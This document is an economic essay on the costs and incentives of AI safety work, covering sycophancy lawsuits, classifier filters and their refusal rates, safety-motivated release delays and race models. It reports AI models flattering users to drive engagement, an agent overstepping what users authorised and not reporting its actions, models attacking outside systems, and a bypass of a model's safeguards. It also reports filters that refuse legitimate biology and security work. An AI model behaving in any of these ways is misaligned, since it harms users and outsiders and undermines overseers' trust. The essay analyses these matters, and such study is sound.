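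Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight argue that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and cite its sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. They want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Oregon sued in November for at least $2.035 billion, as Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The state accuses OpenAI of designing flattering responses to hook users. In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it would keep improving them.

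The states have recently succeeded with similar claims against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A payment of that size would probably outweigh whatever OpenAI gained from a few months of extra flattery. But the settlement is only a rough guide to what OpenAI might pay, since Meta settled with nearly every state and over different products.

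Delay makes legal liability a weaker deterrent. Suppose flattery earns a developer an extra $800 million this year but creates a 50% chance of a $2 billion court judgment in five years. The expected cost is $1 billion, more than the gain. But if the developer values future money at 10% less for each year of waiting, that cost is equivalent to only about $590 million today, and flattery still looks profitable. A company that urgently needs growth to attract investors may discount future losses more steeply.

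The cases also concern deaths, delusions and violence, while most of the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured was far milder and more common. Few people would sue because a chatbot persuaded a relative not to apologise. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by training its models to recognise people in crisis. That would be a real improvement, but the models could still flatter everyone else, so most of the sycophancy would remain.

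### Whether less flattering models lose users

The A/B test of HH is the most direct evidence that flattery attracts users, because it compared versions on real customers. But the test was short, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures. The "wow" bump came from training on user preferences in general, which probably also improved some answers in legitimate ways.

Some evidence also suggests that a developer can reduce the dangerous part of sycophancy and keep its users. In April 2026, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and recommended getting help, according to the Russian news site The Insider. The vast majority of ChatGPT's users had moved to GPT-5.2 by January. OpenAI had made that model warmer than GPT-5, so warmth doesn't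 seem to require agreeing with delusions.

ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot in October 2026, with nearly half of the American market, according to the states' complaints. Retiring GPT-4o evidently didn't cause a mass departure. But people may have stayed out of habit or for other features, and we can't tell from market share how much faster ChatGPT would have grown with a more flattering model.

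A friendly tone may not fully make up for the loss of flattery. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like. Approval of their behaviour made people significantly more willing to use the AI again, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. Participants read only one reply, so tone might matter more over months of use. Still, a developer whose chatbot stops telling users they are right should expect some of them to prefer a rival that continues to do so.

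That risk gives a developer reason to want its competitors held to the same limits. Levy reports that after Meta settled, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the October lawsuits by calling for policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company.

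## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse: who pays and who benefits

Developers add safeguards to stop their models from helping users grow dangerous viruses or break into hospitals' computers. Unlike flattery, which harms the chatbot's own user first, this kind of help gives the user what they wanted and harms people who may never have used the product. A hospital gets the same protection whichever chatbot it buys, so it has little reason to pay extra for one with these safeguards. Nearly all of the benefit therefore belongs in E, the benefit to outsiders, while the developer and its customers bear the costs.

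### How the filters work

The main safeguard is a filter (or classifier), a smaller AI model that estimates how likely a conversation is to be dangerous. One filter checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. The filter is separate from the main model, so it avoids the loss of reasoning ability that refusal training can cause.

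A stricter threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, because the two often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Questions about that research could look much like questions from someone planning to poison people.

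*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train such filters using a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It allows a model to explain high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers trained the filters on them. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain. The output filter updates its estimate of harm with every word or so, so customers can start reading immediately instead of waiting for the complete answer.

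### What the filters cost

The 2025 filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary Claude.ai requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points. With that increase in refusals, a service with 100 million ordinary requests a day would refuse another 380,000.

Human attackers had a little more success. Anthropic reports that people found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions, in a bug bounty on its first generation of filters. Anthropic had earlier invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a method that extracted detailed answers to all ten test questions. But that prototype refused far more harmless requests than the version described above.

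Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filters much cheaper by using two stages. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The average cost per request is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

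where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In an early version, the first stage cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Its average cost was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times that of using the second stage for everything.

The final version replaced the first stage with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it generates text. For one open Google model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the early version's.

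The table compares four designs. The last column shows how often paid attackers found a serious weakness.

| Design | Computing (2025 design = 100) | Refusals per million requests | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 730 | 19 |
| One filter that sees request and answer together | 150 | 380 | 9 |
| Two stages | 28 | 360 | 9 |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 500 | 5 |

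The final version refuses 500 requests per million, 87% below the original 3,800, and Anthropic advertises that comparison. But the 2025 design refused only 730 per million when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, so the new design accounts for a fairly small part of the fall. The final version also refuses more requests than the two-stage version. Its lead in the last column is uncertain, because it rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the new filters would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

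Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on running its model. The old filters would add $23.7 million and the new ones about $1 million. If the research that produced the new filters cost $10 million, it would pay for itself in less than six months at a developer that was going to filter anyway. A developer without filters would start paying $1 million a year and would probably lose some sales as well. The research therefore made the safeguard much easier to adopt, but a developer that cares only about profit still needs some other reason to adopt it.

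Other developers have cut costs in the same way. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews these systems, reports that Google DeepMind combined a probe with one of its cheaper Gemini models and got better results than with the Gemini model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But new kinds of monitoring can raise costs again. OpenAI now also checks for misbehaviour by the model itself whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for customers, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

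### What customers notice

Refusals fall unevenly across customers, which an average of 500 per million requests does not show. Suppose biologists send 1,000 of every million requests and receive half of the refusals. The system would then refuse a quarter of their requests, while most other customers would never see a refusal.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than on any earlier model. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to a weaker Claude model, so most customers got a worse answer rather than none. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filters. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional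 biology research or drug development.

Filters can also hurt a model's rankings. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that in a computer-use test, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened. But the effect is small on most work. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for the same model with lighter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

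Some customers also have to give up privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which is awkward for a law firm or a bank. It is building a system that runs the checks on data the customer stores, and in the meantime it exempts eligible customers. These measures may keep them as buyers, but they are another expense that exists only because of the safeguard.

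### One model, two products

Anthropic wins back some of the lost sales by selling the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 has lighter ones, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved customers pay nothing extra for lighter safeguards. Anthropic gains by keeping customers who would have had little use for Fable.

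Fable blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its systems to find weak points. A penetration testing firm can apply for access to Mythos, and large customers can use Mythos through Anthropic's code-scanning product without separate approval. Vetting takes staff time, and some customers will give up or fail to qualify. A freelance security researcher probably has more trouble proving good intentions than a large bank.

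With better filters, fewer customers need to apply. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

Turning away a legitimate security team can harm outsiders too. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has worked with Anthropic all year to find weaknesses in its code, and one of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. A security firm reported that every other leading model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic chose these customer testimonials, so they may overstate the product's value. But if a refused customer leaves a vulnerability unfixed in widely used software, the resulting harm counts against E. A filter that blocks attackers and defenders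 equally could therefore have a much smaller net benefit than the number of blocked attacks suggests.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Filters offer little protection when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. Moonshot, a Beijing company that releases its models this way, tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

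The released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the released model failed twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%.

Penetration testers would feel this loss directly, because they have to find a weakness and then prove that an attacker could use it. A company that only wants to repair its own code needs the first skill more than the second. Such a company may have lost less, but Moonshot's single score doesn't separate the two skills, and the material Moonshot removed included research on finding weaknesses. Customers who do no security work probably lost very little.

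Security customers also avoid some of Fable's drawbacks. They don't have to apply for access, no filter interrupts their work, and they can keep confidential code on their own machines. A skilled firm could train the missing material back in. A well-organised criminal group could too, so the protection is weaker than the drop in the score implies.

Moonshot said it didn't want to release weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points to another possible motive. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software weaknesses. Moonshot must have made its training choices before then, but it may have seen such rules coming. If so, it accepted the lower score partly so that it would be allowed to sell abroad.

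### Whether safeguards pay by preventing a ban

A filter that customers dislike could still be profitable if it prevents a scandal or a government ban. Suppose a filter costs a developer $50 million a year in computing and lost sales, and a month-long ban would cost $500 million. The filter pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a ban by at least 10 percentage points. If research cuts the filter's cost to $5 million, a 1-point reduction is enough. Cheaper filters make this argument much stronger, even though they don't attract customers.

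On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses.

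The strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used didn't prevent a ban, and the behaviour that led to the ban was available elsewhere. Strong safeguards may even have made a bypass more newsworthy, because a model without a filter has nothing to bypass. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Without a team that could build one quickly, Anthropic might have lost many more weeks of sales. The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The truce may not last, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described it as fragile.

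The safeguards had already benefited Anthropic before the ban. In the spring the company had considered this class of model too disruptive for existing safeguards and limited it to a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. The private return on that work includes all the profit from selling Fable earlier if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model back, but if it would have released the model anyway, the work only added costs and annoyed customers.

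In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company gets better at flagging misuse. Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Fable 5.2 and other existing models remain on sale. If better filters end the pause a month sooner, Anthropic gains a month of sales of a new model, which could bring in far more than the research costs.

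But that return exists only because Anthropic set the condition for itself. A rival that releases its models regardless would gain nothing from the same research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers who want something newer can switch. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the same essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Companies often describe themselves this way, and Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic does the right thing at a cost only some of the time. Still, Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and if Amodei had thought the pause would raise profits, he would presumably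 have told shareholders so.

### When a rival has no safeguard

A filter on one model protects outsiders less if attackers can switch to another. Suppose a criminal group could do $100 million of damage with the leading model and $60 million with the best unfiltered one. Filtering the leading model then prevents only $40 million of damage. Similarly, Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a lower score if weaker, widely available models can already do what it unlocks.

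Downloadable models are still some way behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, performed significantly below the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5, according to TechInformed. The institutes still judged that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it instructions and a way into the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than its predecessor, even after Moonshot's cuts.

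The Decoder reports that the British institute estimates open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. A filter on today's leading model may therefore lose much of its value to outsiders within about half a year, unless the open models that catch up have lasting safeguards of their own. The developer's costs continue for as long as the filter runs.

Legitimate customers can switch too. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own coding agent and that DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work. Neither company seems to have chosen Kimi to avoid a filter. But a security firm that can't get approval for Mythos now has an alternative it can download, and Anthropic loses that sale without making an attack any less likely.

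The threat of a ban also works poorly against downloadable models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for every user at once, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, and Forkast notes that people can run them on offline machines. A government can still punish the developer or block its next release, but a ban can do little to contain a model once its weights are out.

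A head start of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla can fix the weaknesses that Mythos finds in Firefox before a downloadable model is good enough to find them. Defenders have fewer quick fixes in biology, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than updating a browser. Filters on the leading models could delay a biological attack, but only until an equally capable model was available without them.

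## Delayed models: the cost of time spent on safety

A filter costs a developer some sales of a model already on the market, but holding a model back costs the developer every sale the model would have made in the meantime and gives rivals time to catch up. Two developers accepted such delays in autumn 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, and Anthropic put off training a new one.

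### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as an agent that needed less human help than its predecessor. On 28 September it announced that the model hadn't met its safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved at hard tasks, giving up on them less often. The improvement and the faults may be connected, since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its instructions.

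Customers would have disliked these faults too, so cancelling the release was close to ordinary quality control. The release could also have caused another incident at a bad time for OpenAI. Some of its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another had recently got into an Australian health database. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

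The cancellation probably cost OpenAI fairly little. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before the cancellation. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers therefore waited a month or two for an upgrade and had very recent models to use in the meantime.

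### Anthropic's postponed training

Anthropic's delay came much earlier, before pretraining began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive argues that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely, and describes steps Anthropic has taken by itself. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

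Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait matters because AI already does much of the work of building AI. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it notes that Anthropic's October share filing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real.

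### What six weeks could cost

A delay can cost a developer sales, market share and progress on later models. It can also leave staff and chips idle, or tie them up in less profitable work. No public figure shows what Anthropic expects to lose, but a rough calculation can show which of these costs matters most. It needs four assumptions:

- Anthropic earns $4.5 billion a year. This was its approximate annualised revenue in July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). It is badly out of date, but the results scale in proportion, so ten times the revenue would mean ten times the loss.
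- The new model goes on sale exactly six weeks later than it would have.
- It would have raised revenue by 20%. This number is invented.
- Half of any lost revenue would have been profit, after paying for computing. This is also invented.

If customers keep using the old model, Anthropic loses six weeks of the extra revenue, which is 0.2 × $4.5 billion × 6/52, or about $104 million. If some customers leave, it also loses what they were already spending.

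| $ million | Everyone waits | 5% of revenue leaves for a year | 10% leaves for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost by selling the new model later | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Revenue lost to rivals | 0 | 225 | 900 |
| Profit lost | 52 | 164 | 502 |

If customers who account for more than about 2.3% of revenue leave for a year, losing them costs more than the delay itself. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether customers leave than on how good the new model is.

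There is reason to expect some customers to leave. Most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from businesses that build its models into their own products. These businesses can often switch by connecting their software to another model, although they have to test it first. Anthropic has also lost a market by waiting before. It finished training the first Claude in summer 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision to wait likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is probably an extreme case, because hardly anyone used chatbots yet and the first good one could win a whole market. By contrast, Anthropic's customers already had Fable 5.2 in late 2026, and they won't notice the delay until the next model would have been ready.

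Moving staff to safety work also adds to the cost. Constantin reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. If 150 people cost $1 million a year each, six weeks of their time costs about $17 million. The capability research they would otherwise have done could be worth far more than their salaries, and they may stay in their new jobs long after the six weeks. Chips freed by the delay are a smaller worry, because Anthropic can use them to serve customers or run the smaller experiments that continue.

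Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that the delay cost little, because anyone who had read the October filing already knew about it. Tech Trenches also reports that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

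A delay may offset these costs by preventing a recall, an accident or a theft. Better protection of the weights could be valuable to Anthropic even if it cared only about profit, since a thief could run the model without having paid to train it. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion. If all customers wait for the model, the delay has to lower the chance of a theft by 2.6 percentage points to pay for itself. If the company loses 5% of its revenue for a year, the delay has to lower the chance by about 8 points, which is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work.

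### How much a delay slows AI down

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

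The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, which it uses to estimate how much a policy delays a capability. The result is so small because Anthropic has postponed a training run but not the research behind it, so its researchers can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and such models are very uncertain in general.

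If Lifland is right, the table above probably overstates Anthropic's losses, because customers would get a better model after the wait. The benefit to outsiders would also depend almost entirely on what Anthropic achieves in security and alignment during those weeks, because the world would gain hardly any extra time to prepare.

The 14-day wait is shorter, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

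Each wait loses little research time because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model speeds up research by 10%, for example, 14 days of work with the old one would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, a loss of 1.3 days. But this loss recurs with every new model, whereas Anthropic has postponed pretraining only once.

### Safety as a budget

A developer that accepts a delay is giving up some usefulness to get some safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, models this tradeoff in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice. Somebody who wants more safety can therefore develop techniques that provide more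 safety for each unit of usefulness lost, or pressure or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

Suppose a developer is willing to delay each new model by six weeks to fix serious weaknesses, and each fix takes two weeks, so it fixes three. A technique that halves the time per fix lets it fix six in the same six weeks. Pressure that doubles the delay it will accept also lets it fix six, but it then loses twelve weeks of sales instead of six, so it has more reason to resist the pressure.

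The model fits two kinds of developer well. One shares your view of the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears what a less careful competitor would do if that competitor caught up. The other cares less about the risks than you do but will make concessions up to some total cost, perhaps because valuable employees might otherwise quit. Those employees can ask for the measures that give the most safety for the money, and they are well placed to check that the company keeps its promises.

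For a developer in a hurry, capability research can, surprisingly, increase safety. If each extra advance is worth less to the developer than the last, it will give up more progress for safety when it can make progress faster. Redwood Research thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and conversations at parties.

The post also describes when the model fails. If the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the developer will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may have little to do with risk. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience. Laws have to name measures in advance and rely on what outsiders can verify, and companies lobby to change them. More pressure can then produce safety theatre, so it makes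 more sense to ask for particular measures, chosen partly for how easy they are to explain and check. The author thinks such cases may be more important than those the model describes well.

A developer that mainly wanted to look cautious would have a reason to prefer dramatic delays to effective ones. Anthropic's announcement shows how this could happen. The six-week delay got the headlines, but Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait slows AI more. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose the six-week delay for appearances, since its stated purpose was to make time for security and alignment work, which is a separate goal from slowing AI down.

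### Why a developer might want its rivals bound too

Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no developer wants to slow down first, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

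*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

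With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the size of its lead. If Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the rival doesn't try. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by cutting corners and overtaking.

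We can then add a legal minimum of 0.6, which isn't part of the original model, and compare a rule for the leader alone with one for both teams.

| | Who wins | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Leader | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Minimum for the leader only | Rival | just under 0.4 | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| Minimum for both | Leader | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

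If only the leader has to be careful, the rival overtakes it and the world is no safer. If both have to be, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, because the rival would have to break the law to overtake. Each then earns twice what it would with no rule. A purely selfish leader would therefore lobby for the shared rule but refuse to adopt the same standard alone.

The original paper also found that more teams, greater enmity between them and, less obviously, better information about each other's progress can all increase the danger. But the model has only one race and one winner, so it exaggerates what a cautious company loses. Anthropic and OpenAI can both sell models at a profit, and a company that releases one model six weeks late can recover with the next.

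### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei's essay proposes a law for companies at the frontier, built on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
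3. Independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle would apply a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait to its American rivals. Each would lose research time, but none would fall behind another by obeying, so the cost to each company should be much lower than if it waited alone. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risks.

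An American law can't bind Chinese developers in the same way. Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, and estimates it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely behind American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies delayed their releases longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the lead might shrink by much less than the length of the delay. The American companies would still lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

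Critics suspect that such rules are meant to protect Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written in its own favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, made a similar argument against the new essay in November 2026. He objected that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with such rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut everyone else out. He added that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but did not discuss aligning the officials who could switch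 it off.

A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it. Anthropic already has outside evaluators and a short waiting period, so a law requiring them would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. The leader in the race model also gains from a shared safety minimum.

The rest of the proposal fits the charge less well. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably ask for protection from state laws and lawsuits in return. Amodei asks for neither, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. He wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A long waiting period would also hurt Anthropic more than most companies. WPXI reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks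 about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself.

Le Pogam's objection applies more strongly to the testing and auditing rules, because a new company might have to pay nearly as much as Anthropic to comply, with far less revenue. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by funding the tests with a fee based on each company's revenue.

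## Why firms invest too little in reliability

Rules that bind a whole industry make most sense if companies would do too little without them. A developer might neglect protection against bioweapons because its customers hardly notice it. It can also have good commercial reasons to turn down reliability work that would be worth doing for society, even though customers want reliability and often pay for it. Four of these reasons would hold even if no user enjoyed flattery: an unreliable system can harm people other than the buyer, buyers often can't judge reliability before they pay, rivals can copy what a developer publishes, and the businesses that build on a model keep part of the gain when it improves.

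### Harm to outsiders

A company whose coding agent deletes its database will demand a better agent or cancel its subscription. But if the agent breaks into a stranger's database, the company may never find out, and the agent's developer may lose nothing.

Tsoy's formula for accident costs, which fall in proportion to 1/n^β as the amount of safety data n grows, can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a firm pays λ for each unit of data and bears only a share s of the accident costs. (The share is an addition to the original formula.) The firm then chooses the n that minimises

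s × b/n^β + λn

where b is the accident cost when n = 1. The solution is n = (sβb/λ)^(1/(1+β)). If β = 0.5, a firm that bears a quarter of the costs buys about 40% as much data as one that bears all of them, and total accident costs are about 59% higher. Partial responsibility therefore achieves quite a lot, because the first batch of data prevents the most accidents. A firm that bears none of the costs buys no data at all.

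For everyday reliability, s is usually well above zero, because an agent that oversteps its instructions mostly does so in its own customer's systems. For most misuse, s is close to zero.

### Faults that buyers can't see

A developer may also invest too little in reliability when all the harm falls on the buyer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic explanation, using second-hand cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to be sold.

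But only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 1, owners of cars better than 1 refuse to sell. The cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the average falls again. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

In a less extreme market, sales continue but quality suffers. Buyers who can't tell sellers apart judge them all by the average, so a seller who improves its product mostly raises the reputation of the whole group. AI developers can share a reputation in a similar way. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. If one developer's accident puts businesses off AI in general, its rivals lose sales too, so part of the benefit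 of preventing an accident goes to them.

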